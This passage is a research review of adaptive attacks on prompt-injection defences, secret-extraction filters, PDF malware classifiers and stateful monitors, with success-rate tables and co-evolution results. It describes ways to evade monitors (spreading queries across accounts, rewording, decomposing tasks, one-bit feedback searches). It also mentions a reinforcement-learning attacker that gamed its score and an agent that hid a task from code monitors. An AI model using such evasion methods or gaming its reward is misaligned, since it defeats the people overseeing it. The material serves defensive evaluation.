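A second language model, the critic, reads the target's output and rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers rejected AgentDojo's yes-or-no result as the score because using it meant "essentially turning the problem into a random search". They also rejected the log-probabilities that AutoDAN used. When the defence was a detector, the program also gave the attacker the detector's decision and confidence. Few real attackers would see that confidence, and the next section covers what happens when a defender hides it.

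In the reinforcement-learning experiments, one attacker learned to raise its score without producing meaningful evidence against the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to rule out such cases.

### Eight defences under search

Two of the eight defences, Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from the rest. Four are separate classifiers, or detectors. MELON compares two runs of the agent, and Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The table gives success rates for the defences that can be added to any model.

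| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
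| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report in summary that the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, compared with as little as 1% for static attacks. Both figures depend on the model. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the static attack. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

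Against Meta-SecAlign alone, the fixed attack had a 5% success rate, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Meta-SecAlign's resistance to known injections was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

The search also reached a success rate of 90% or more against three of the detectors on Gemini. Its success rate against PIGuard was lower, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks this much harmless material will stop some attacks too, and the researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

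GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack. The researchers believe a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the other models better than GPT-5 Mini, on which Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because they ran only one search per scenario and found high variance between runs.

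### What knowing the defence was worth

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as coming from the material the agent read and flags an injection. The defence relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of its paper and code. The same search reached 100% with no defence, so MELON lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points for an uninformed attacker and by only 5 for an informed one.

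The uninformed search had no information about the defence, but its mutator started with extensive knowledge of prompt injection, and the search had feedback on which attempts had worked. It succeeded in about three quarters of the scenarios. Adding information about the defence's design raised that to 95%. This is one comparison on one model, but security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and on that assumption a defender should plan for the 95% figure.

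### How much work selection did

Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. They tried the grid-based algorithm and a simpler one that kept all its candidates in a single pool. The grid-based one worked better in a few settings, so they used it everywhere without further tuning. They give no figures for this comparison and report no search that used only a yes-or-no score, so both their claims about the algorithm are judgments from experience. The claim about yes-or-no scores is, however, consistent with the panel of switches.

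The number of queries is more informative. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either prompting defence. If the program proposes eight injections per round, as the paper seems to mean, half of these successes came within two rounds. Selection could have acted only once by then, so these early successes must be due mostly to the mutator. Selection had more chances to act on harder targets, such as MELON on GPT-5 Mini, where the median was 110 queries, or about 14 rounds on the same assumption.

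Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers suspect that running more attempts in parallel would help more than running each search for longer. Best-of-N's results also suggested this.

The search doesn't seem to have invented any new strategies. In a quick look through its injections, the researchers noticed none that weren't already in the literature or online, and the mutator could have learned them all in training. The search selected among these strategies and found wording that suited a particular target.

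### Search against five hundred people

The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants, who wrote injections for agents in AgentDojo. Participants could see each agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which agents had a defence.

The people and the search faced the same defence, model and task in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours people because it sets one search against a crowd. If forty people each had an independent 10% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 98.5% of the time. The researchers expect that the search would do much better with several independent runs.

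Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others, but it suggests that the search was about as good as a strong individual competitor and that the crowd's advantage came mostly from its size and variety.

For five of the defences, the competition also measured the share of all submissions that succeeded with and without the defence. In 17 of the 30 model-defence pairings, the share was higher with the defence on. This is probably because the number of attempts and the skill of the people making them varied between challenges, rather than because the defences helped attackers. Only MELON lowered the share on most models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%.

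### What the study left out

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can defeat it in a day. A defender may still care whether an attack takes hundreds of attempts, because each one is a chance to notice the attacker.

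The benchmarks also differed, because the researchers followed each defence's original tests where they could. A rate from AgentDojo therefore can't be compared with one from a set of harmful requests.

"The Attacker Moves Second" set out to test each defence alone. It states that the attacks still work when several filters are combined, but gives no figures for this. The closest evidence comes from the runs that added another defence to Meta-SecAlign. In most of these, the final success rate was close to that of the same defence on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. With PIGuard, for example, the search succeeded 64% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 61% on ordinary Llama. But Meta-SecAlign did slow the attack, raising the median number of queries from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and by a factor of two to six across all the pairings.

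The researchers didn't test systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material so that an injection can't add new actions. They left these systems out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker would know the policy and could also target the labels that mark material as trusted, or the person who approves unusual actions, because an injection might still reach these parts of the system.

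### An evolutionary attack on stored secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler situation, in which a user tries to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. Their evolutionary loop sent ten attacks per round and kept the best five for a language model to rewrite. It also drew on a library of more than 40 strategies and tried neglected ones when progress stalled.

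The score gave partial credit, with 0.30 for each secret in a reply, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. It came from exact text matching, which avoids the errors of a critic model.

In campaigns of 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly strong. In longer campaigns, the attack scored at least 0.9 against all five that the team tested individually, apart from a filter on the chatbot's output. These defences lasted between 39 and 277 rounds. The longest-lasting one, which placed security rules at both ends of the system prompt, had leaked no more than a phrase after 25 rounds, so it would have done well in a static test or a short adaptive one.

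The score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. It could reward an attacker for extracting one secret and then two, but the secrets usually came out together, so the score gave the search little guidance. Such a search behaves much like repeated sampling by an informed proposer. If the chance of a breakthrough is roughly the same in every round, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to its mean, so a defence that lasted 277 rounds in one campaign isn't necessarily better than one that lasted 84.

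The output filter blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It had no recorded leaks in six runs of 5,000 attacks each, although the paper gives the total as 15,000 instead of 30,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text, so both would have missed a secret revealed in altered form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

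When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, the highest score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10, less than the score for a single secret. The combination therefore protected all three secrets, even though each layer had failed on its own. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Layering did better here than in the Meta-SecAlign result, although this was one campaign on a much simpler task.

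The team also attacked three commercial models with no added defence, using each model as its own attacker. All three revealed every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took 10 rounds to reach their highest scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. Because the attacker changed along with the target, the difference in rounds could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger target.

### Replies from the designers of defences

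In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) had tested their defence mainly on static attacks. These succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, down from 14.7% without the defence. GCG was the only adaptive attack they tried. They call their work an initial step and don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

Two of the same designers later worked with Chawin Sitawarin, who had built the evolutionary search for *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), they acknowledge that adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to weak, fixed injections in its training examples and to a training penalty for moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour on injected text, where that model is unsafe. The new method instead compares the model's behaviour with the undefended model's behaviour on the same request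 with the injection removed. It also trains on stronger injections, each the best of 240 that a search produced.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the base model, the evolutionary attack succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo scenarios within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%. The designers were testing their own defence, but their team included the person who built the attack, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to a badly configured attack.

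He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran a similar genetic search and other adaptive attacks against seven existing defences, using much smaller models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. This supports the general conclusion, but the gap is much smaller than the one on Gemini. Even this gap may be overstated, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. The team's own defence, which trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's task, kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%.

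Low scores from an adaptive attack can also mean that its search never made any progress. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against a published adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack's score stayed at zero throughout, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks.

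### A stronger mutator

By late 2026, static injections had stopped working on the leading models, and many of the adaptive attacks from 2025 were hard to repeat because their developers hadn't released the code. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, replaced the single mutator with 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, can see one another's best attempts, and have a combined 320 queries per scenario.

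The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model might refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, which would hide whether it can ignore an injection. Choosing the right tool earned 0.4 of the score, and filling in its details correctly earned the rest.

Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the most resistant target. When it attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Against the other six models, it succeeded in 90% to 99%. The researchers switched off the separate defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so these figures are for the models alone.

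The attacking model's ability made a large difference. The average success rate within 150 queries was 61% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 77% with Argon. The search procedure was the same, so the improvement came from the better attacking model.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the strategies the attackers started with, using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. A fixed library of strategies that had worked on an older model raised Flash's success rate as an attacker from 9% to 27%, but Argon's only from 65% to 66%. When the attackers began with an empty library and added each strategy that succeeded against the current target, Flash reached 39% and Argon 95%.

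## What happens when the defender limits feedback, watches for the search or retrains

The targets in those experiments did not change during an attack. They answered every query, nobody closed an attacker's account after repeated failures, and some searches could use a detector's confidence score. Real defenders can hide that score, look for signs of a search in incoming queries, or retrain the filter on attacks that a search has found.

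### Hiding the score

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding a classifier's score might be enough to stop EvadeML. Many real services already hide it. An email provider, for example, only accepts or rejects an attachment. On the panel of switches, replacing the count of correct switches with a yes or no made the search about fifteen thousand times longer.

Dang, Huang and Chang tested the idea in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, using the same 500 malicious PDFs and two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. Their program, EvadeHC, edits files at random and checks them in a sandbox, much as EvadeML does, but it receives only "accept" or "reject" from the classifiers.

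EvadeHC recovers a graded score by counting. If a program keeps making random edits to a malicious PDF, two things eventually happen. The malware stops working, and the classifier starts accepting the file because little remains of what made it look malicious. Usually the malware breaks first. For one file that the researchers examined, it broke after 42 edits on average, while the classifier took 60 edits to accept the file. EvadeHC scores each series of edits by

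$$s=m-r,$$

where *m* is the number of edits at which the malware stops working and *r* is the number at which the classifier first accepts the file. A positive score means that the classifier accepted a file that still worked. A negative score shows how far the series fell short.

In each round, EvadeHC makes 20 random series of edits and keeps the best five. Suppose the malware breaks after 42 edits in one series and the classifier accepts the file after 60, for a score of −18. In another series the numbers are 45 and 50, for a score of −5. Both series failed because the malware broke first, but the second came closer. EvadeHC goes back to the file after 33 edits in the second series, about three quarters of the way to the point where the malware broke, and begins new series from there.

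The counting takes few queries because broken malware almost never starts working again, and a classifier that has accepted a file rarely rejects it after more random edits. The program can test the middle file in a series, discard the half that can't contain the change of verdict, and repeat. This finds the change among 64 files in six queries.

Dang and colleagues explain the method with a simple model in which every file has two hidden quantities that start at 1. The first reaches zero when the malware breaks, and the second when the classifier accepts the file. An average edit lowers the first by 0.024 and the second by 0.017, so the malware usually breaks before the classifier accepts it. The search looks for series of edits that happened to lower the second quantity unusually fast and builds on them, in effect estimating the score that the defender tried to hide.

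In the model, counting would fail if each hidden quantity could only be 0 or 1, because every working file that the classifier still rejects would be equally promising and selection could not favor any of them. The panel of switches comes close to this. Random flips take an average of 1,048,575 tries to fix a panel with one wrong switch and about 1.11 million to fix one with twenty, so counting flips would hardly distinguish the two. PDFs are easier because a few dozen random edits are enough to change the verdict.

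### What selection added without a score

EvadeHC got all 500 files past both classifiers, usually with hundreds of queries per file. Hiding the score had not made evasion infeasible.

The researchers also ran two random baselines, which make the same kind of random series but always start from the original file. These also succeeded on every file, but took an average of 1,048 series against PDFrate and about 1,550 against Hidost. EvadeHC usually needed 60 to 120 series against PDFrate, and no more than 220 against Hidost for 95% of the files.

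Long series of random edits were enough to evade Hidost when the program could try more than a thousand such series, although EvadeML's results had made it seem unlikely that unguided sampling would work.

The paper's claim that EvadeHC needs up to 450 times fewer queries is a misleading measure of how much selection helps, because it comes from a comparison with the cruder baseline, which submits every file in a series to the classifier. The other baseline, which submits only the last working file in each series, made two to four times as many classifier queries as EvadeHC and ran six to ten times as many sandbox tests. Against Hidost, the average search took 6.7 hours with the cruder baseline, 40 minutes with the other baseline and 5 minutes with EvadeHC.

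Selection mattered more when the classifiers were harder to evade. Dang and colleagues lowered the score at which each classifier rejects a file and limited every search to 2,500 queries. They also ran EvadeML, which still had access to the scores but could not reuse mutations from earlier files. The table shows the share of files that each program got past the classifier.

| Classifier and threshold | EvadeHC, verdicts only | EvadeML, with scores | Better random baseline |
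|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 instead of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 instead of 0.5 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.75 instead of 0 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

EvadeHC did better than EvadeML with less information from the classifier. The researchers suggest this is because EvadeHC also measures how close the malware is to breaking, whereas EvadeML checks only whether it has broken. That is plausible, but the comparison slightly favours EvadeHC. The researchers had tuned EvadeHC on 100 of these files and ran EvadeML with settings close to its published ones.

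A stricter threshold protected PDFrate and Hidost much better than hiding the score did. It might also have little effect on accuracy for ordinary files, since PDFrate's designers had reported little difference between thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. But Dang and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless files the stricter classifiers rejected. They also suggest having a classifier randomly reverse some of its verdicts on borderline files, which would interfere with the counting, but didn't test this.

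Nasr and colleagues expected a yes-or-no score to reduce their own search to random guessing. EvadeHC shows that a search with such a score can do better than that if the attacker can find another measure of progress. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated search with one bit of feedback per query had got past two commercial classifiers for language models, after hundreds of thousands of queries and many flags. Limiting feedback may still be worthwhile, because a longer search gives the defender more chances to notice it.

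### Detecting related queries

Dang and colleagues recognized this weakness in their attack, EvadeHC. It submits hundreds of similar files, so they proposed that a classifier store past submissions and look for groups of files that resemble one another.

Researchers call a defence that watches for the search a stateful defence, and they developed it mainly for image classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the defence turns each query into a list of features, stores the list, and compares it with those of earlier queries. If its similarity to any of them exceeds a set threshold, the defence rejects the query or bans the account. According to the paper, one such defence, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

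The earliest version, Stateful Detection by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, measures how close each new query is to its nearest neighbours among recent ones. It clears its memory every time it detects an attack. *Blacklight* (2020) found that Stateful Detection therefore caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker could lose one account and continue with another. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and looks for overlaps in a database that covers every user.

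A defence that compares queries across all users is harder to escape by changing accounts, but it is also more likely to accuse innocent people. Suppose that two unrelated queries have a one-in-a-million chance of looking alike. If the service compares a new query with a million stored ones, the chance of at least one accidental match is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

The service can reduce false alarms by comparing queries only within an account and waiting for several matches before it acts. Suppose it acts on the fifth match, and 1% of an innocent user's queries happen to match an earlier one. An innocent account that sends 50 queries has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of triggering the defence. A search that sends 300 related queries from one account triggers it on the sixth. But the same search could avoid triggering it by sending five queries from each of sixty accounts.

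The figure of 1 in 7,000 assumes that accidental matches are independent, which is unrealistic. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. Someone who rewords a question several times because the first answers were unhelpful would look suspicious for the same reason.

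Alternatively, the defender can flag accounts that send many queries scoring close to the classifier's threshold. A search for prompts that get just past the threshold will produce many of these. EvadeHC should be easy to spot this way, because its counting is used to find the exact point where the verdict changes. However, according to the 2026 paper, an attacker with several accounts can get around any defence that considers each account separately.

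Attackers can also make their queries less alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks on image classifiers adjust the direction and size of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger the defence. The paper argues that the underlying mistake is comparing queries one pair at a time, which produces false alarms on harmless queries and is easier for an adaptive attacker to beat.

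### Monitoring language models

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes a prototype that follows a whole conversation, using signals such as the perplexity of each query as well as its similarity to the previous one. A low threshold for suspicion catches more attacks early but interrupts people with complicated, legitimate questions. The paper suggests that a service could monitor suspicious users more closely or ask them to log in again, instead of blocking them outright.

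After its one-bit result, AISI advised developers to add "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A filter that checks each interaction separately can block the same attacker thousands of times without detecting that the attempts are related.

Such monitoring is less useful the more false alarms it raises. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) judges a monitor by how many attacks it catches at a chosen false-alarm rate, on the grounds that operators can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them belong to an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of attack conversations with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of them along with about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A false-alarm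 rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms, which a small team could check by hand.

Monitoring is probably most effective against blind search. Best-of-N sent up to 10,000 scrambled copies of a single request, which would be easy to link because they share the same underlying wording. A mutator model can reword a prompt completely, and Nasr and colleagues' searches against prompting defences on Gemini often succeeded within 14 queries. To stop such a search, a monitor would have to recognise it within a handful of attempts, and a threshold that low would flag many innocent users.

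An attacker can also run most of the search against a classifier other than the defender's. Most of the files that EvadeML evolved against Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker could have submitted just one of them to PDFrate without its operator seeing the search.

Monitors can also miss attackers who don't search. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that reasons over many separate conversations to find groups of harmful questions, and decomposition attacks still often got past it. These attacks should be harder to detect than an evolutionary search, because the questions need not resemble one another and the filter may never block any of them.

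Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help. The benchmark paper cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program's code. Monitors that just received a longer record missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it.

### Retraining on evolved files

A defender can retrain a filter without first detecting an attacker, by running the search privately, collecting the successful attacks and teaching the filter to recognise them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this with EvadeML in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*.

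The researchers had EvadeML attack a classifier, starting from 40 malicious files. They added the resulting files to the classifier's training data, retrained it and ran EvadeML on the new version, repeating this until the search found nothing new. Then they ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files.

The experiment used several versions of the classifiers, including the version of Hidost that EvadeML had originally attacked and a revised Hidost that has far fewer features because it merges paths with similar meanings. The PDFrate copy used a support vector machine instead of a random forest.

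Before retraining, the original Hidost resisted a corrected version of EvadeML on 16 of the 100 files. Xu and colleagues had reported that it resisted none, but Tong and colleagues found a bug that had caused EvadeML to test the wrong features. The revised Hidost resisted only 2% of searches, even though its designers had intended the changes to make it harder to evade.

Retraining raised the share of new EvadeML searches that the original Hidost resisted from 16% to 96%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. This took ten rounds, and EvadeML kept finding many new evasions during the first few. Stopping after one or two rounds would have fixed some particular attacks but left the classifier weak. Running EvadeML for more generations made little difference against the final version.

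### Simulating the attack

Running EvadeML is slow because the sandbox has to open every file. Most research on robust classifiers avoids this by changing the list of features directly, without building a file. In Tong and colleagues' version, a simulated attacker starts with the features *x*ᴹ of a malicious file and looks for a new list *x* that minimises

$$f(x)+\lambda\sum_i\left(x_i-x^M_i\right)^2.$$

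Here *f* is the classifier's score and *λ* is the penalty for each change. If every feature is 0 or 1, the sum is the number of features the attacker changed. With *λ* at 0.005, changing 20 features adds a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker changes them only if that lowers the score by more than 0.1.

There may be no working PDF with the features on the final list. For example, the simulated attacker can delete the feature that records the script, and the simulation penalizes this no more than deleting the author's name. A classifier trained on such examples may learn to detect attacks that can't happen and still miss ones that can.

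Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. They found eight among the original Hidost's 6,087 features, seven among the revised version's 961 and four in PDFrate. One example is the path to a script that runs when the file opens. They then repeated the simulation without letting the attacker change these features.

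The table shows the share of 100 files on which a fresh EvadeML search failed.

| Classifier | No retraining | Retrained on real evolved files | Retrained on simulated changes | Simulated changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hidost | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Revised Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFrate, features recorded only as present or absent | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |

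Training on simulated changes protected both versions of Hidost less well than training on real files did. It was enough to protect PDFrate, but PDFrate then detected noticeably fewer malicious files when set to give very few false alarms. Keeping the conserved features fixed in the simulated changes closed most of the gap for Hidost and made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary files than training on unrestricted changes did.

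The last row surprised the researchers. PDFrate became completely resistant to EvadeML, without retraining, when it recorded only whether each feature was present, not how often it occurred. The researchers don't fully explain why. Later tests showed that resistance to EvadeML didn't guarantee resistance to other attacks.

### Features that an attack cannot give up

The features that best separate malicious from ordinary files are often not conserved. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features for the original Hidost, only three were conserved. They attribute this partly to the habits of malware writers, which were also the problem with PDFrate's font count.

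A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML search, but it was impractical because it missed 11% of malicious files when set to flag 4% of harmless ones. Many harmless PDFs also contain scripts, so the features that malware needs often appear in ordinary documents. These features work better as limits on the simulated attacker than as the only basis for identifying malware.

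These features are also useful only if the classifier reads the file correctly. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that disguised certain names in the PDF so that PDFrate's software failed to recognise them. The classifier that relied only on conserved features then detected none of the files. The classifier retrained on simulated changes that left those features fixed still detected 98% of them, apparently because it had also learned to use other evidence.

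### A different attacker

The classifiers retrained on EvadeML's files did much worse against other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to add features that make a malicious file look harmless. In most cases, its evasion rate against the retrained classifiers was 100%. Ordinary PDFs with malicious code inserted also defeated most of the retrained classifiers. Yet EvadeML had seemed the more powerful attack, because it can delete and replace objects as well as add them.

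The classifiers trained on simulated changes that left conserved features fixed resisted MalGAN completely and generally did better against the other attacks. The MalGAN result may be partly due to the test's similarity to their training, since MalGAN, like the simulation, changes lists of features and doesn't build actual PDFs. But they also did well against attacks that used real files.

Even an exhaustive search by mutation and selection finds only some of the possible attacks. EvadeML's edits and donor files determine which attacks it can find. Ten rounds of retraining blocked almost all the evasion methods that EvadeML could find, but not some that it rarely or never tried.

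### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

Tong and colleagues retrained the classifier repeatedly, but EvadeML used the same methods each time. In co-evolution, the attacker and the defender both change. Dong and colleagues say that a new attack changes which defences work, and a new defence changes which attacks are worth keeping. So the defender keeps changing the attacker's fitness function.

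*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, with the language model Qwen3-8B as the defender. The researchers then tested versions from different stages against one another, using 100 starting cases that neither side had trained on. Against the original defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 55.81% before co-evolution to 92.59% at the end. The final defender resisted much better, but the final attacker, the strongest it had trained against, still succeeded 49.82% of the time.

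In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) co-evolved a jailbreak attacker with a separate classifier that reads prompts. The attacker keeps a pool of strategies, adds new ones from public sources, and creates others by mutation and crossover. The final classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. A classifier trained on the same amount of data, but using a fixed set of prompts from the final attacker, caught 89.6%. Most of the benchmarks are fixed collections, so these figures give little evidence of how well the classifier would handle an attacker who adapts.

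A more informative test used kinds of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. As the attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of these unfamiliar attacks fell from 54% to 26%. It fell only to 49% when the classifier kept training against the original 50 strategies, and to 38% when the pool grew but the attacker received no feedback from the current classifier. Adding strategies and adapting them to the defender therefore contributed about equally. The researchers acknowledge that newly evolved attacks continue to expose weaknesses.

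Retraining on attacks can also make a filter more likely to block anything unusual. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by disguising harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones and training the classifier to allow them. Without the disguised harmless requests, the share of ordinary practical questions that the classifier allowed fell from 98.8% to 81.5%, and without any harmless requests in training, it fell to 58.2%. Both changes increased the share of harmful prompts caught, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred the version trained without harmless requests. Even when trained with all the harmless requests, the classifier blocked 20% of the prompts in a test set of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones.

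Qi and colleagues also tested their attacker against defenders from two earlier co-evolution projects, Lifelong Safety Alignment and MAGIC. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against each defender. These defenders had all trained against an attacker that was also learning, but not against this one. The test comes from a rival team, though the result matches what happened when classifiers retrained on EvadeML were tested against MalGAN.

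Co-evolution may narrow the range of attacks that a defender sees. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained both sides with reinforcement learning and found that the attacks tended to become alike. The paper warns that this may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Tava found a similar loss of variety when only the attacker was learning. If an attacker earns its reward by repeating one successful trick, the defender gets little practice against others.

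When an attacker evolves with the defender, a low success rate could mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker has stopped finding new techniques. Testing against attacks whose techniques did not appear in training helps to tell these apart. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) separates such attacks from those whose techniques did appear in training and from the co-evolved attacker.

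Retraining has had mixed results against fresh searches. Ten rounds of it cut EvadeML's success rate against the original Hidost from 84% to 4%, but Rainbow Teaming still succeeded 39% of the time after one round. SecPO, which also trained on injections found by a search, held up well against three adaptive attacks.
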